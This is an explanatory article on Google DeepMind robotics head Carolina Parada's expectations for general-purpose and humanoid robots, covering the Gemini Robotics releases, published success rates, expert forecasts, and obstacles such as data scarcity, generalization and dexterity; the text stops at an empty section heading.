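# Carolina Parada on how close general-purpose robots are

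## Who is Carolina Parada, and what does she mean by a general-purpose robot?

Carolina Parada is an engineer who heads the robotics team at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. The team builds Gemini Robotics, a family of AI models that control robots and are based on Gemini, Google's general model for text, images, sound and video. It is working towards a general-purpose robot, meaning one that can do many different tasks in many places, including tasks nobody trained it for. Most robots at work today either follow a fixed program or have a person steering them remotely. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), Parada described what they do as "narrow, repetitive task sequences".

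Since early 2025, Parada has spoken often about how close general-purpose robots are and what obstacles remain. Her remarks are interesting because few people see more of the unreleased work than she does, but her position also gives her a product to promote.

### Career

Parada worked on speech technology and self-driving cars before moving to robotics. According to an older staff page, Google Research's *Carolina Parada*, she spent seven years in Google's speech group, where she led work behind the "Ok Google" trigger phrase, Google Assistant and Voice Search. She spent two years at Nvidia, the chipmaker, leading the camera perception team for self-driving cars. She then led Google's robot mobility and robot vision groups.

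Some of her speech papers are about reacting quickly on a small computer, which robots also need to do. One describes a speech recogniser that ran on a Nexus 5 phone, seven times faster than real time. In another, a small program on the device listens for "Ok Google" and sends the audio to a larger system on a server, which filters out most of the false alarms. Gemini Robotics began with a similar division between a small local model and a large remote one.

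The 2022 robotics paper *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, which Google Research lists among her publications, is closer to her present work. Parada and a large group of colleagues wanted to address a weakness of language models. When asked how to clean up a spill, a model gives a sensible answer that a particular robot may be unable to follow. So they used a robot that had already learned a set of skills, let a language model propose which to use next, and weighed each proposal by an estimate of whether the skill would work in the robot's current surroundings. The team still separates planning from movement in much the same way.

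Parada was head of robotics at Google DeepMind by April 2025, according to Meares (2025) in *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*, a feature on Google's company blog. Vincent Vanhoucke led the robotics work there in October 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Trojan Trio Make Waves at Google DeepMind* (2023).

Her exact rank is less clear. CES's *Carolina Parada*, a speaker page for the Las Vegas technology fair, lists her as a senior director in January 2026. That July, the RAISE Summit in Paris billed her as "VP and Head of Robotics" for her keynote, *From Language to Motion* (2026), but its speaker biography, *Carolina Parada*, still said "Senior Director". Blanco's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a November post on a web-hosting firm's blog, also calls her a vice president. She signs her Google DeepMind articles with her name alone. Most likely, she was promoted in the first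 half of 2026 and nobody updated the biography.

### "AGI in the physical world"

Parada describes the team's goal as "solving AGI in the physical world". She used the phrase in September 2025, in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, and again in the July 2026 launch article. According to RoboHorizon's write-up, *DeepMind's Vision*, she called this goal the team's "north star" in an interview with The Humanoid Hub.

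Google DeepMind defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, according to Europa Press' *Google DeepMind abrirá un nuevo laboratorio de robótica en EE.UU* (2026). This definition does not fully apply to robots, because physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher take some thought but also a good deal of grip, balance and touch. Neither of Parada's two articles gives a test for the phrase, such as a number of household tasks or a success rate, so a reader cannot tell from them what would count as having solved it.

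Parada was more concrete at the first launch, in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (2025), where she named three qualities that a useful robot model needs. It must be general, able to adapt to different situations. It must be interactive, adjusting at once if someone rewords an instruction or moves a cup. And it must be dexterous, able to do the kinds of things people do with their hands and fingers. Her examples of dexterity were folding origami and packing a snack into a Ziploc bag.

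A story she told Meares helps show what she means by "general". Before the launch, her team tested a two-armed research robot on things that were new to it. They put her shoe on the table and asked the robot to put some pens inside. Then they brought out a toy basketball hoop and asked for a "slam dunk", which the robot managed on the first try. "The robot had never seen anything related to basketball," Parada said. One success in an internal test, chosen for a company blog, is little evidence of reliability, but the story does show where she expects generality to come from. Gemini's training text and pictures presumably included slam dunks, even though the robot data did not. Her team trained on a very large number of tasks and relied on Gemini's general knowledge for what that training didn't cover. The usual practice was to train a robot on one task until it mastered it.

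Parada also wants one model that can run any robot, whatever its body. She told The Humanoid Hub that a model that solves the physical world must be "smart enough to go embody into any robot". She said that "the same set of weights" (the learned numbers inside the model) already worked on three quite different machines: the two-armed ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms, and Apollo, a humanoid from the company Apptronik. RoboHorizon reports that she considers humanoids an important shape because people designed the world around their own bodies, but that she expects many other kinds of robot to exist alongside them.

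That was still a goal in March 2025, when the team had trained its model mainly on ALOHA and Parada wrote only that it could be "specialized" for Apollo. By November 2026, Google DeepMind was advertising a model for "any type of robot, from tabletop robots to full humanoids" in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Dotson (2026), in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*, names two of the robots it runs on, the Apollo 2 humanoid and a two-armed Franka with simple grippers.

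The Information's *In Robotics, Google Goes Android to Tesla’s Apple* draws a comparison with phones, where Google supplies Android to many manufacturers and Apple makes both the phone and its software. The comparison may be becoming slightly less accurate. In October 2026 Google DeepMind announced a robotics laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for a hardware team it had assembled over the previous year. Aaron Saunders, formerly chief technology officer of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, leads the hardware work, Europa Press reported.

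Parada told Meares that robots will eventually be "just another surface on which we interact with AI", like phones or computers.

### How a Gemini Robotics system packs a lunch

Two AI models and a layer of conventional software control the robot. The embodied reasoning (ER) model interprets the scene and plans. The vision-language-action (VLA) model turns each step of the plan into movement. The conventional software is a low-level controller that drives the motors.

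Suppose someone asks a robot to pack a child's lunch, a job that machines running Gemini Robotics have done. The request goes to the ER model together with pictures from the robot's cameras. The model identifies the lunchbox, bread and grapes and estimates each one's position and size. It then breaks the job into steps, perhaps opening the box, putting the bread in a bag, closing the bag, adding the grapes and shutting the lid. The model can also search the internet for missing information. In Parada's example, a robot sorting rubbish looks up the local recycling rules.

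The ER model passes the first step to the VLA as a plain sentence, such as "open the lunchbox". The VLA combines that sentence with camera images and readings from the robot's joints, and outputs a series of numbers that specify movements. Google DeepMind (2026) describes these inputs and outputs in the model card, a short technical description, for the version that runs on the robot. Since version 1.5, the VLA can also write out some reasoning before the robot moves. In Parada's example, the robot is told to sort clothes by colour. The model first reasons that white clothes go in the white bin and the rest in the black one. It then selects the red sweater to pick up, and finally plans a detail of the motion, such as drawing the sweater closer to make it easier to grasp.

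The numbers then go to the low-level controller, which is specific to each robot body. The controller drives the motors and enforces limits, for example on force and speed. In her March 2025 article, Parada lists the classic safety measures at this level: avoiding collisions, limiting contact force and keeping a mobile robot stable.

Meanwhile, the ER model keeps checking the camera images. It sends the next step once the box is open, and it can have the VLA try again if the bag has slipped to the floor. Parada wrote that by July 2026 such sequences could last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

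In March 2025, the ER model was mainly for roboticists who wanted to connect it to their own controllers, and it could run a robot by writing code, without a VLA. The ER model began directing the VLA step by step in September 2025.

The VLA itself was also divided, for speed. A large model can draw on more of Gemini's knowledge, but it needs data-centre hardware and is slow. A chatbot can spend seconds "thinking", as Ars Technica's June 2025 article *Google’s new robotics AI can run without the cloud* notes, but a robot that is losing its grip on a jar has to react sooner. The first Gemini Robotics therefore paired a larger model in the cloud with a small, fast one on the robot. Parada described this hybrid design to The Verge in *Google DeepMind’s optimized AI model runs directly on robots*.

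The drawback of the hybrid version is that the robot needs a good connection, which a warehouse or basement may not have. In June 2025, Parada introduced a version that runs entirely on the robot, in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*. One part interprets the images and chooses an action, and a second part, the action decoder, converts that choice into movement. The whole cycle takes 250 milliseconds, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device*. Ars Technica still rated the hybrid version better.

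### The releases

Parada wrote the launch article for each of the main releases, most recently *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

- 12 March 2025: Gemini Robotics, the first VLA in the family, and Gemini Robotics-ER, the first ER model.
- 24 June 2025: Gemini Robotics On-Device, a smaller VLA that needs no network.
- 25 September 2025: Gemini Robotics 1.5 and ER 1.5, which work as a pair, one planning and the other moving.
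- 30 July 2026: Gemini Robotics 2, ER 2 and On-Device 2, which add control of a humanoid's whole body and teamwork between robots.
- 10 November 2026: Gemini Robotics 2.5, a new VLA aimed at better dexterity, reliability and safety.

Google DeepMind opened ER 1.5 and then ER 2 to developers through Google AI Studio, its public tool for building on Gemini. As of July 2026, it offered the VLAs only to selected partners. Any competent programmer can therefore test the planning, but evidence about the movement comes mostly from Google DeepMind and its partners.

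### The record of her views

Parada's launch articles are the fullest source and the most cautiously worded. In the credits of the July 2026 article, she thanks Google's legal, marketing and communications teams along with the engineers, and "we" refers to the company throughout. The articles are good evidence of what Google DeepMind was willing to say publicly on a given date, but weaker evidence of what Parada privately expects.

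She can say more in interviews, though their quality varies. She appeared on Google DeepMind's own podcast, hosted by the mathematician Hannah Fry, on 22 May 2025, but a company podcast does not replace questioning by an outsider. The Verge and Ars Technica questioned her the following month and used her answers in short news stories about the On-Device release.

The October 2025 interview with The Humanoid Hub ranged more widely and includes one of her more specific remarks about timing. It comes second-hand, through RoboHorizon, whose writer quotes her and adds enthusiastic commentary that is easy to mistake for her views. For example, the writer, not Parada, says that the intelligence is the product, "not the metal shell it occupies".

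Jeff Frick recorded a conversation with Parada on 12 December 2025 at the Humanoids Summit in Mountain View, California, and released it the next month as Turn the Lens' *Carolina Parada* (2026). On the episode page, Frick lists topics including training data, teleoperation and learning from video. His description there of robots that "walk, roll, fly, and swim" goes well beyond the arms and humanoids in Parada's launch articles.

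Her conference talks add less. The public programme for CVPR, a large computer vision conference, lists the title and time of her 15 June 2025 keynote, *Gemini Robotics, Bringing AI to the Physical World*. The Paris keynote has a short abstract.

None of these interviews and talks dates from 2024, and the earliest comes from a product launch, so they cannot show what Parada expected before Gemini Robotics existed or whether its results changed her mind. Her remarks that don't help the company deserve the most trust. She told Meares, in a feature meant to celebrate the new models, that helpful robots in the home were "some years away", and she conceded in the July 2026 launch article that the team's robots still had to get faster.

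## How soon does she expect general-purpose and humanoid robots?

Parada's clearest remark about dates comes from her October 2025 interview with The Humanoid Hub. RoboHorizon quotes her as saying that everybody on the team used to think "this will happen after my career", but that they now discuss "how far out are we talking? Five years? Are we talking 10 years?"

Five to ten years from the interview is late 2030 to late 2035. Parada was describing a discussion within her team and didn't say which answer she favours, or whether she accepts either, so the remark isn't quite a forecast. It's also unclear what "this" refers to, because RoboHorizon leaves out the interviewer's question and introduces the quotation with a sentence about machines that learn by watching a person. A robot could learn that way and still be too slow or unreliable for anyone to buy. Parada could believe that such learning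 is five years away and a useful household robot fifteen without contradicting the quotation.

The remark is better evidence that the team's opinion has changed. For an engineer in mid-career, "after my career" means something like 20 or 30 years, so the team has cut its estimate by half or more. RoboHorizon doesn't report what changed their minds. Large language models were presumably a major reason, although Parada said that ChatGPT surprised her team less than others in 2022 because they had already worked on such models internally.

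Her other remarks are vaguer. For example, she told Meares that home robots were "some years away". Her June 2025 interview with The Verge gives no date, and Turn the Lens' description of her December 2025 conversation with Jeff Frick contains no forecast.

### The home as a late frontier

Parada is firmer about where robots will arrive late. She told The Humanoid Hub that the home will be "one of the last frontiers" because it is so unstructured. In a factory, engineers decide where the bin stands, how bright the lights are and which parts the robot will handle. A household robot has to cope with whatever it finds, including unfamiliar utensils and children who get in the way. Turn the Lens describes this as a problem where "every case is a corner case", a corner case being a rare situation that the designers didn't plan for.

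If homes come last, robots could be doing varied work in factories well before they are useful in a kitchen, and a single estimate of five or ten years for "general-purpose robots" doesn't show that gap.

Parada expects humanoids to be one kind of robot among many, so she treats them as a separate question. In July 2026, she showed the smaller On-Device 2 model running three two-armed robots: Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen. The model could adapt to a new two-armed body in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

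Bloomberg's *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026) quotes the goal as an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot". By that standard, a wheeled robot that could do any household job would count as a success, but a humanoid that could only sort brackets would not. Parada's expectations for general-purpose robots could therefore turn out right even if humanoids disappoint. That view is easier to hold at Google, which leaves most robot bodies to other companies.

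### What other people expect

In the autumn of 2025, five to ten years was a common estimate for when robots could enter everyday life. Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of the humanoid maker Apptronik, told Investment Reports (2025) that humanoids could become a familiar part of it within that time, depending on technical progress. He expected them in manufacturing, healthcare and hospitality first, and eventually in homes. His reason was that robots were changing from single-purpose machines into ones that can adapt and learn. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, thought AI could bring robots into homes in five to ten years, Davies and Kroet (2025) reported that November in *Robots could reach our homes within 10 years, says Boston Dynamics CEO*.

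The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both men were running companies that build robots, and Parada thanks both companies as partners in her July 2026 article. They had probably seen many of the same demonstrations and had similar reasons to be hopeful. Five to ten years is also a convenient range for a company because it is close enough to interest investors but too distant for anyone to check soon.

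Ravinder Dahiya, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Northeastern University, was more doubtful. He was responding to the September 2025 release, in which Apollo sorted items and handled clothes on request. In Northeastern University's *Humanoid robots in the home?*, he calls the combination of robot vision with language models "a step in the right direction" but says humanoids are still far from human sensing or thinking. His main reason is that developers have plenty of images and text to train on but far less data about touch, and a robot needs all its senses in an uncertain environment. Dahiya develops electronic skin for robots, so he has an interest in touch being what they lack. But his argument supports Parada's own view that robots will come to homes late, because homes are uncertain environments.

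Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor, objects to the reasoning behind many short forecasts. When The Robot Report asked him about claims that robots would outperform human surgeons within five years, he called them hype, far ahead of anything researchers in the field would recognise. He said most of those researchers are nervous about the popular analogy with ChatGPT, that AI has mastered language and vision, so humanoids must be next.

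Parada's approach depends on a milder version of that analogy, since her team relies on Gemini's general knowledge in cases like the toy basketball hoop. Goldberg argues that such knowledge may not carry over to physical skill. A model can learn what a slam dunk is from text and pictures, but it still has to control the arm well enough to put the ball through the hoop.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose company makes wheeled robots for warehouses, is the most pessimistic. He says several humanoid companies plan for robots to replace people in manual jobs and do the work just as well for less money. He calls the belief that this will happen within decades "pure fantasy thinking", and notes that others predict it in as little as two years.

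Brooks and Parada may disagree less than it seems. He rejects the idea that a robot will soon be able to replace a human worker, and she has not promised one by any date. It's hard to tell how far apart they are, because her team's stated goal is "AGI in the physical world" and there is no test for whether that goal has been met. If it means matching people at manual work generally, her team is discussing five or ten years for something Brooks thinks is many decades away.

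Outsiders also have little experience to base a forecast on. Nathan Labenz makes this point when introducing two of Parada's colleagues, Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and Ted Xiao, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Gemini Robotics*. People can't easily get a robot to experiment with, as they can with a chatbot, and he thinks many forecasts of AI's effects overlook robotics as a result. For the same reason, few people outside the industry can check whether insiders are too hopeful.

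### Whole-body control in July 2026

Earlier models from Parada's team moved only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, was the team's first to control the whole robot. In Parada's example, someone asks Apptronik's Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

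This was a big advance over the first release 16 months earlier, and a household robot would need the ability. The success rates were much less impressive. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports, from the company's own charts, that Apollo succeeded 68.4% of the time on one whole-body test of picking things up.

Results were worse for finer work with the hands. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* cites success rates of 44% for tying a rubbish bag and 40% for sealing a ziplock bag. Parada's article lists sealing a ziplock bag as something the new model can do, which is true, but at that rate it fails in three attempts out of five.

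The robots were also slow, pausing over movements that people make without thinking. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, told reporters that true dexterity was still far off. He added that people adjust after one or two mistakes, while robots learn far less efficiently. Parada acknowledged in her article that speed and precision had to improve. Neither seemed to think a household humanoid was close.

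### The Mercedes-Benz trials

The November 2026 trials used Apollo 2 robots running an ER model and Gemini Robotics 2.5 on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A production line should be an easier setting than a home. The robots did kitting, which means collecting parts into sets for assembly. They took loose metal brackets out of a bulk bin and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. The success rate was 96%, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), and the project is still a proof of concept.

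The trials fit Parada's expectation that robots will reach homes late. Metal brackets are rigid, and the robot knows in advance which ones it will handle. The job as described doesn't obviously need legs, and a pair of arms on a stand might have managed it, so the trials are weak evidence about whether a humanoid is the right shape for factory work.

The robots also needed extra training. Cardenas said that their performance improved markedly after just a few weeks of it and fell only slightly on the real production line, according to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), an article in a Chinese financial newspaper. The small drop is encouraging, because a change of lighting or a shifted bin can disrupt a robot trained only in a laboratory. But Cardenas gave no figure for the drop, and he sells the robot. A few weeks may be quick by factory standards, but a robot that needs that much training for one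 job is still some way from one that can do jobs nobody trained it for.

Google DeepMind also tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquid with a pipette. Gasgoo and several Chinese outlets report that it improved on an earlier model by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task. Dotson presents these numbers as the success rates themselves, but they seem to be gains. A 100% gain would double the success rate, which could mean a rise from 45% to 90% or from 10% to 20%.

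The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 gives results for three individual tasks in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026):

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

These large improvements are the best support in the 2026 results for the shorter end of the five-to-ten-year range. A robot that couldn't close the lid at all now nearly always can. But it still fails at the two ordinary household chores on the list, one a quarter of the time and the other almost half the time. Three tasks out of 200 are too few to show how typical these results are.

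### What a 96% success rate means

The Mercedes-Benz result is hard to judge without more detail about the test. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the task took or how fast the line was running, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article describes the robots as working autonomously, but neither it nor Gasgoo reports how often a person stepped in or what happened to the brackets that went wrong.

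The robots' true success rate is much less certain if they made only a few attempts. If they failed once in 25 attempts, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. If they failed 40 times in 1,000, the range narrows to about 95% to 97%.

A commenter quoted by 智东西 thought the remaining 4% was what mattered on an assembly line, but how much it matters also depends on what counts as a success. If 96% is the rate per bracket, the robot will get about one bracket in 25 wrong. At half a minute per bracket, somebody would have to sort out a mistake about every twelve minutes, which might cancel much of the saving from using a robot. But if a success meant filling a whole container with, say, ten brackets, the rate per bracket would be about 99.6%, and mistakes would be roughly ten times rarer.

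Small failure rates also add up over a long task. Tidying a kitchen might take 20 steps, and one failed step can spoil the job. If each step succeeds 96% of the time, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the robot has about a 44% chance (0.96^20) of completing all 20. For the whole job to succeed 96% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time, which means failing about a twentieth as often.

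Real failures are unlikely to be fully independent. A robot that has misjudged the height of the table may fumble several steps in a row. Its failures are then concentrated in a few bad runs, and more than 44% of its runs finish without a mistake.

A robot can also do much better if it notices its mistakes and tries again. If the ER model detects every failure and the VLA gets one more try, with the same 96% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.84% of the time and the 20-step job about 97% of the time. This may be the quickest route to a useful household robot, but it only works for mistakes the robot can detect and undo, such as dropping a bracket back into the bin, and not for ones like dropping a glass. The robots at Mercedes-Benz may already have been allowed second tries, in which case the 96% includes them and there is less to gain.

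## What does she say still stands in the way?

Parada wrote in July 2026 that most robots "lack the ability to truly learn for themselves or adapt to unpredictable environments", and that moving skills from one robot body to another "remains incredibly difficult". Both problems stem from a shortage of data, which she had discussed with reporters a year earlier. She also says robots will need dexterity, or "finesse", to be useful in homes and workplaces.

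### Data

A language model learns from the enormous amount of text that people have written for other reasons. That text already contains what the model has to produce, which is the next word. A robot model has to produce movements many times a second, such as how far to turn each joint, and people leave no record of these when they make a sandwich. A cooking video shows where the cook's hands went, but not the commands that would make a robot's arms do the same.

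Robotics teams therefore make their own data, mostly by teleoperation. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands. Training then adjusts the model until it responds to similar images and the same instruction roughly as the operator did. This is slow because each demonstration occupies a robot and a person for at least as long as the task takes, and somebody usually has to put the objects back afterwards.

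Parada hopes that a model with enough general knowledge will need few demonstrations. She told The Verge in June 2025 that the On-Device model could adapt to new situations "with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations". At two minutes each, including the reset, 100 demonstrations would take a little over three hours. That is manageable for a factory that wants one job done. But teaching a household robot 1,000 tasks this way would take one operator more than 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, and 1,000 tasks might not cover a home. A person would also need far less practice to learn each task.

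Simulation could supply some of the missing data, since a simulated robot can practise thousands of times overnight without breaking anything. In *Google’s new robotics AI can run without the cloud*, Parada said "there is quite a lot that you can do with simulation", but that her team still needed real data for the most complex dexterous behaviour. The likely reason is that simulators can model contact with a rigid box well, but it is hard to compute how a shoelace or plastic bag bends, sticks and slips. Even a small error in the simulated friction can produce a grip that fails on a real robot.

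Video is the other obvious source, because the internet holds so much of it. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, says in McKinsey's *The turning point for real-world robotics* that its main weakness is that it doesn't record forces, which most tasks involve as well as movement. If she bumps into a fridge, for example, it pushes back, but a video doesn't capture that push. Rus thinks this is why there are so many videos of dancing robots. Dancing involves little contact with objects, so the data is much easier to get.

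Her objection applies more to video than to teleoperation. When an operator uses a robot to pick up an egg, the recording includes the commands that made the robot hold it without breaking it, even if no sensor measured the force. The recording may still leave out what a person would have felt. The model card for the newer on-device version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists text, images and the robot's readings of its own body as inputs, but not touch. Ravinder Dahiya's complaint about the lack of touch data therefore seems to apply to at least one of Parada's models.

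Pete Florence, a former Google DeepMind researcher who runs the robotics start-up Generalist AI, is more hopeful about the data shortage. He claims that robot models, like language models, now improve predictably with more data. If he is right, the shortage is mostly a matter of money. A company could estimate how much data it needs to reach a given level of performance, then pay operators to collect it. Florence has an interest in the claim, since a company like his needs investors to believe that buying data will work.

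Google DeepMind has published a small test on two kinds of robot that were included only in the model's final stage of training. The team measured success as the hours of data per task increased.

| Robot | Model | With least data | With most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | On-Device 1 | 0% | 6.7% |
| SO101 | On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 1 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |

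More data helped in every case, which fits Florence's claim, but it helped the newer model much more. On SO101 it added about 47 percentage points for On-Device 2 and only 7 for its predecessor. A company extrapolating from the older model would have badly underestimated how much the data could help the newer one. The test may have been very small, since all the SO101 rates are multiples of one in 15 and each could come from as few as 15 attempts.

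Parada says On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples, but the adapted robots were still unreliable in this test. Even with the most data, the Dexmate robot failed about a quarter of the time and SO101 nearly half.

### Generalization

No one can collect a demonstration for every situation, so the model has to handle situations that the demonstrations left out. Parada's team tries to achieve this by training it on many tasks at once. A model trained only to fold one shirt on one table can succeed by memorising that table. With thousands of tasks, memorising is harder, and the model does better by learning things it can reuse, such as how to approach a handle. Parada told Ars Technica that the robot model also draws on Gemini's "multimodal world understanding" to do a completely new task, much as Gemini itself can switch from writing poetry to writing computer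 code.

Her team tested this for the first release in March 2025. The blog post *gemini robotics* (2025) summarises the design, which varied three things:

- **The scene:** the robot faced backgrounds or lighting it had not seen in training.
- **The instruction:** someone reworded the request or put typing errors in it.
- **The action:** the objects were in new places, or had a different colour or shape.

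The team compared Gemini Robotics with its own reimplementation of π0, a VLA from the start-up Physical Intelligence, and with a diffusion policy, a type of model that starts with random movements and refines them step by step. Gemini Robotics did better than both. In her launch article, Parada wrote that its average score was more than double that of other leading VLAs.

Doubling the score was a real advance, but the test was narrower than the word "general" suggests. A robot that can fold a blue shirt after practising on a red one has generalized, but that doesn't show whether it could also make a bed. The team also had to train the rival model itself, and developers usually know how to get the best out of their own system.

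Google DeepMind's more recent claims about new tasks differ between its two models. *Gemini Robotics 2*, the company's product page, advertises a model that can do many jobs without having trained for them. In the On-Device 2 model card, published the same month, the company says the smaller model has limited ability to generalize to tasks unlike those in its training data. Both statements can be true, because they describe different models and the company doesn't specify how many new jobs the larger one can do. The model card is probably the better guide for anyone hoping to use the on-device model.

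Rus doubts that language models give robots the kind of knowledge they need. She told McKinsey that the models learn statistical patterns and have neither physics nor common sense built in. At a conference she asked a humanoid to water a plant, which it did slowly and clumsily. She then asked it to water her friend. The robot agreed, picked up the watering can and was ready to pour it over his shoes. In one sense it had generalized well, since it applied a familiar action to a new object, but it didn't understand why people water things. Rus doesn't name the robot or its software, so the story isn't evidence about Gemini, which might well have refused.

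Google DeepMind promoted Gemini Robotics 2.5 as a single model that learns hundreds of skills, from folding laundry to sorting car parts. In *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, Andrew O'Shei (2026), a developer who teaches at Université Paris 8, argues that the number of skills is rarely what keeps factories from buying robots. A robot that misses the corner of a towel can try again and lose a second, but one that drops a bracket on a production line may hold up the whole line. O'Shei says production managers want thousands of consecutive cycles at one station without an unhandled error.

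To have even odds of meeting that standard of 1,000 cycles without a failure, a robot would have to succeed about 99.93% of the time. The robots at Mercedes-Benz managed 96%. But O'Shei's argument is weaker against Parada's approach than against the advertising. Broad training could be what lets a robot learn a factory job in weeks, and a specialised version could then practise that job until it is reliable. A home robot needs broad training because it has to do many different jobs.

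### One model for many bodies

Parada says "the same set of weights" runs ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and Apollo. This matters mainly because training data is scarce. If skills carry over between robots, a demonstration recorded on any of them helps all the others, so a new robot doesn't have to start with almost no data.

Her laboratory had worked on this idea before. RoboHorizon describes RT-X, a Google DeepMind project that pooled data from 22 types of robot in 33 academic laboratories. A model trained on the pooled data learned skills that it didn't learn from one robot's data alone.

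The claim became stronger during 2025. By June, the team had trained its first on-device model only on ALOHA and then adapted it to Apollo and the Franka arms, The Verge reported. Such adaptation takes new data for each robot. In the September launch article, Parada wrote that a new model could transfer motions from one robot to another without specialising for each body. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) attributes this to a new architecture and a mechanism called Motion Transfer, which lets the model learn from data recorded on very different robots.

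One set of weights could run three robots without sharing skills between them, because a large enough model could learn three separate ways of moving and choose between them by looking at the arms in the camera image. To rule that out, researchers have to teach a task on only one robot and then request it on another. Parada's team did this with tasks trained only on ALOHA, and she reported that they also worked on Apollo and the Franka arms.

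All three of those machines have two arms, though, and the team had trained the model on data from each of them. Transfer to a new kind of robot is harder. Parada still called transfer "incredibly difficult" ten months later. Humanoids with five-fingered hands have many joints, and Google DeepMind says On-Device 2 controls such robots poorly.

### Dexterity

The showpiece tasks in 2025 were tying shoes and folding paper. Ars Technica described shoe tying as traditionally difficult but said the On-Device model should manage it without trouble. Robots running the first Gemini Robotics folded an origami fox, according to Meares, although the team had given that version extra training for such long, delicate tasks. The demonstrations were impressive, but a single filmed success doesn't show how often the robot fails.

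Google DeepMind published 11 success rates with the July 2026 release. Utomo (2026) reproduces all of them in *Gemini Robotics 2*, an article for a company that sells customer-service software.

| Task | Robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | 40% |
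| Screwing in a light bulb | Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | 32% |
| Picking up from a shelf | Apollo 2, whole body | 76.3% |
| Picking up from a table | Apollo 2, whole body | 68.4% |
| Picking up from the floor | Apollo 2, whole body | 45.7% |
| Precise insertion | Franka, two-fingered grippers | 89.6% |
| Sorting varied tools into sets | Franka, two-fingered grippers | 78.9% |
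| General picking and placing | Franka, two-fingered grippers | 74.2% |

The five results for finger work are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 attempts at each task. If so, the robot succeeded only three more times at tying a bag than at using a dustpan, a difference that could easily be luck. The gap between unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in is much too large to be luck. Utomo suggests that unscrewing needs little precision, while screwing in means keeping the bulb aligned as it turns. A person does this largely by touch, feeling the thread catch. The result is consistent with Rus and Dahiya's view of touch but doesn't prove it. Google DeepMind's product page nevertheless gives screwing in a bulb as an example of what the model can do.

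Utomo also concludes that the humanlike hands did worse than simple grippers on fine work. The table doesn't show this conclusively, because the two kinds of hand did different tasks. There is no result, for example, for a gripper tying a rubbish bag. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a robot needs fingers for most factory jobs. Utomo deserves more credit for comparing Google DeepMind with four other developers, including Tesla and Figure, and finding that only Google DeepMind had published absolute success rates for each task. Its robots may look worse than their rivals partly because it reported their failures.

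Rus thinks better AI won't be enough. When she was a student, robots measured distance with sonar, which was so imprecise that none of the navigation algorithms worked. The same algorithms worked once laser scanners arrived. She told McKinsey that robot hands have had no comparable advance and need more sensitive artificial skin, more flexible fingers and faster cameras. Parada's team can't fix these problems by improving Gemini, which may be one reason Google DeepMind has assembled a hardware team.

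The November 2026 results suggest that there was still a good deal to gain from software, though it is hard to tell how much from the 200-task evaluation. On the dustpan task, for example, Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded 52% of the time, and 智东西 gave the earlier model's score as zero. But Gemini Robotics 2 had scored 32% on a dustpan task in July, so either the November test was harder or the comparison was with some other model. If the two tests were similar, the success rate rose from 32% to 52% in less than four months, which is good progress but much smaller than a rise from zero.

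Google DeepMind's claims about dexterity changed faster than its results. In July, Parada said her team was still working to achieve "human-level dexterity". By November, the company claimed on its product page for version 2.5 that the model "unlocks human-level dexterity" with 22-jointed hands. In that month's tests, the robot failed to move a hanging mug to a table a quarter of the time, far more often than an ordinary adult would. The phrase may refer to the range of movements the hands can make, but judging by the published numbers, it is wrong as a description of skill.

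The last gains in reliability may be the hardest. Utomo quotes an online comment by a roboticist who says it is easy to write a program that folds T-shirts 90% of the time, because the cloth hangs still and the robot can find the corners and bring them together. Getting to 99%, or folding fast enough that the cloth swings, is "incredibly, incredibly more complex". If the roboticist is right, an improvement from 50% to 90% is a poor guide to how long it will take to reach 99%.

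### Which obstacles have shrunk

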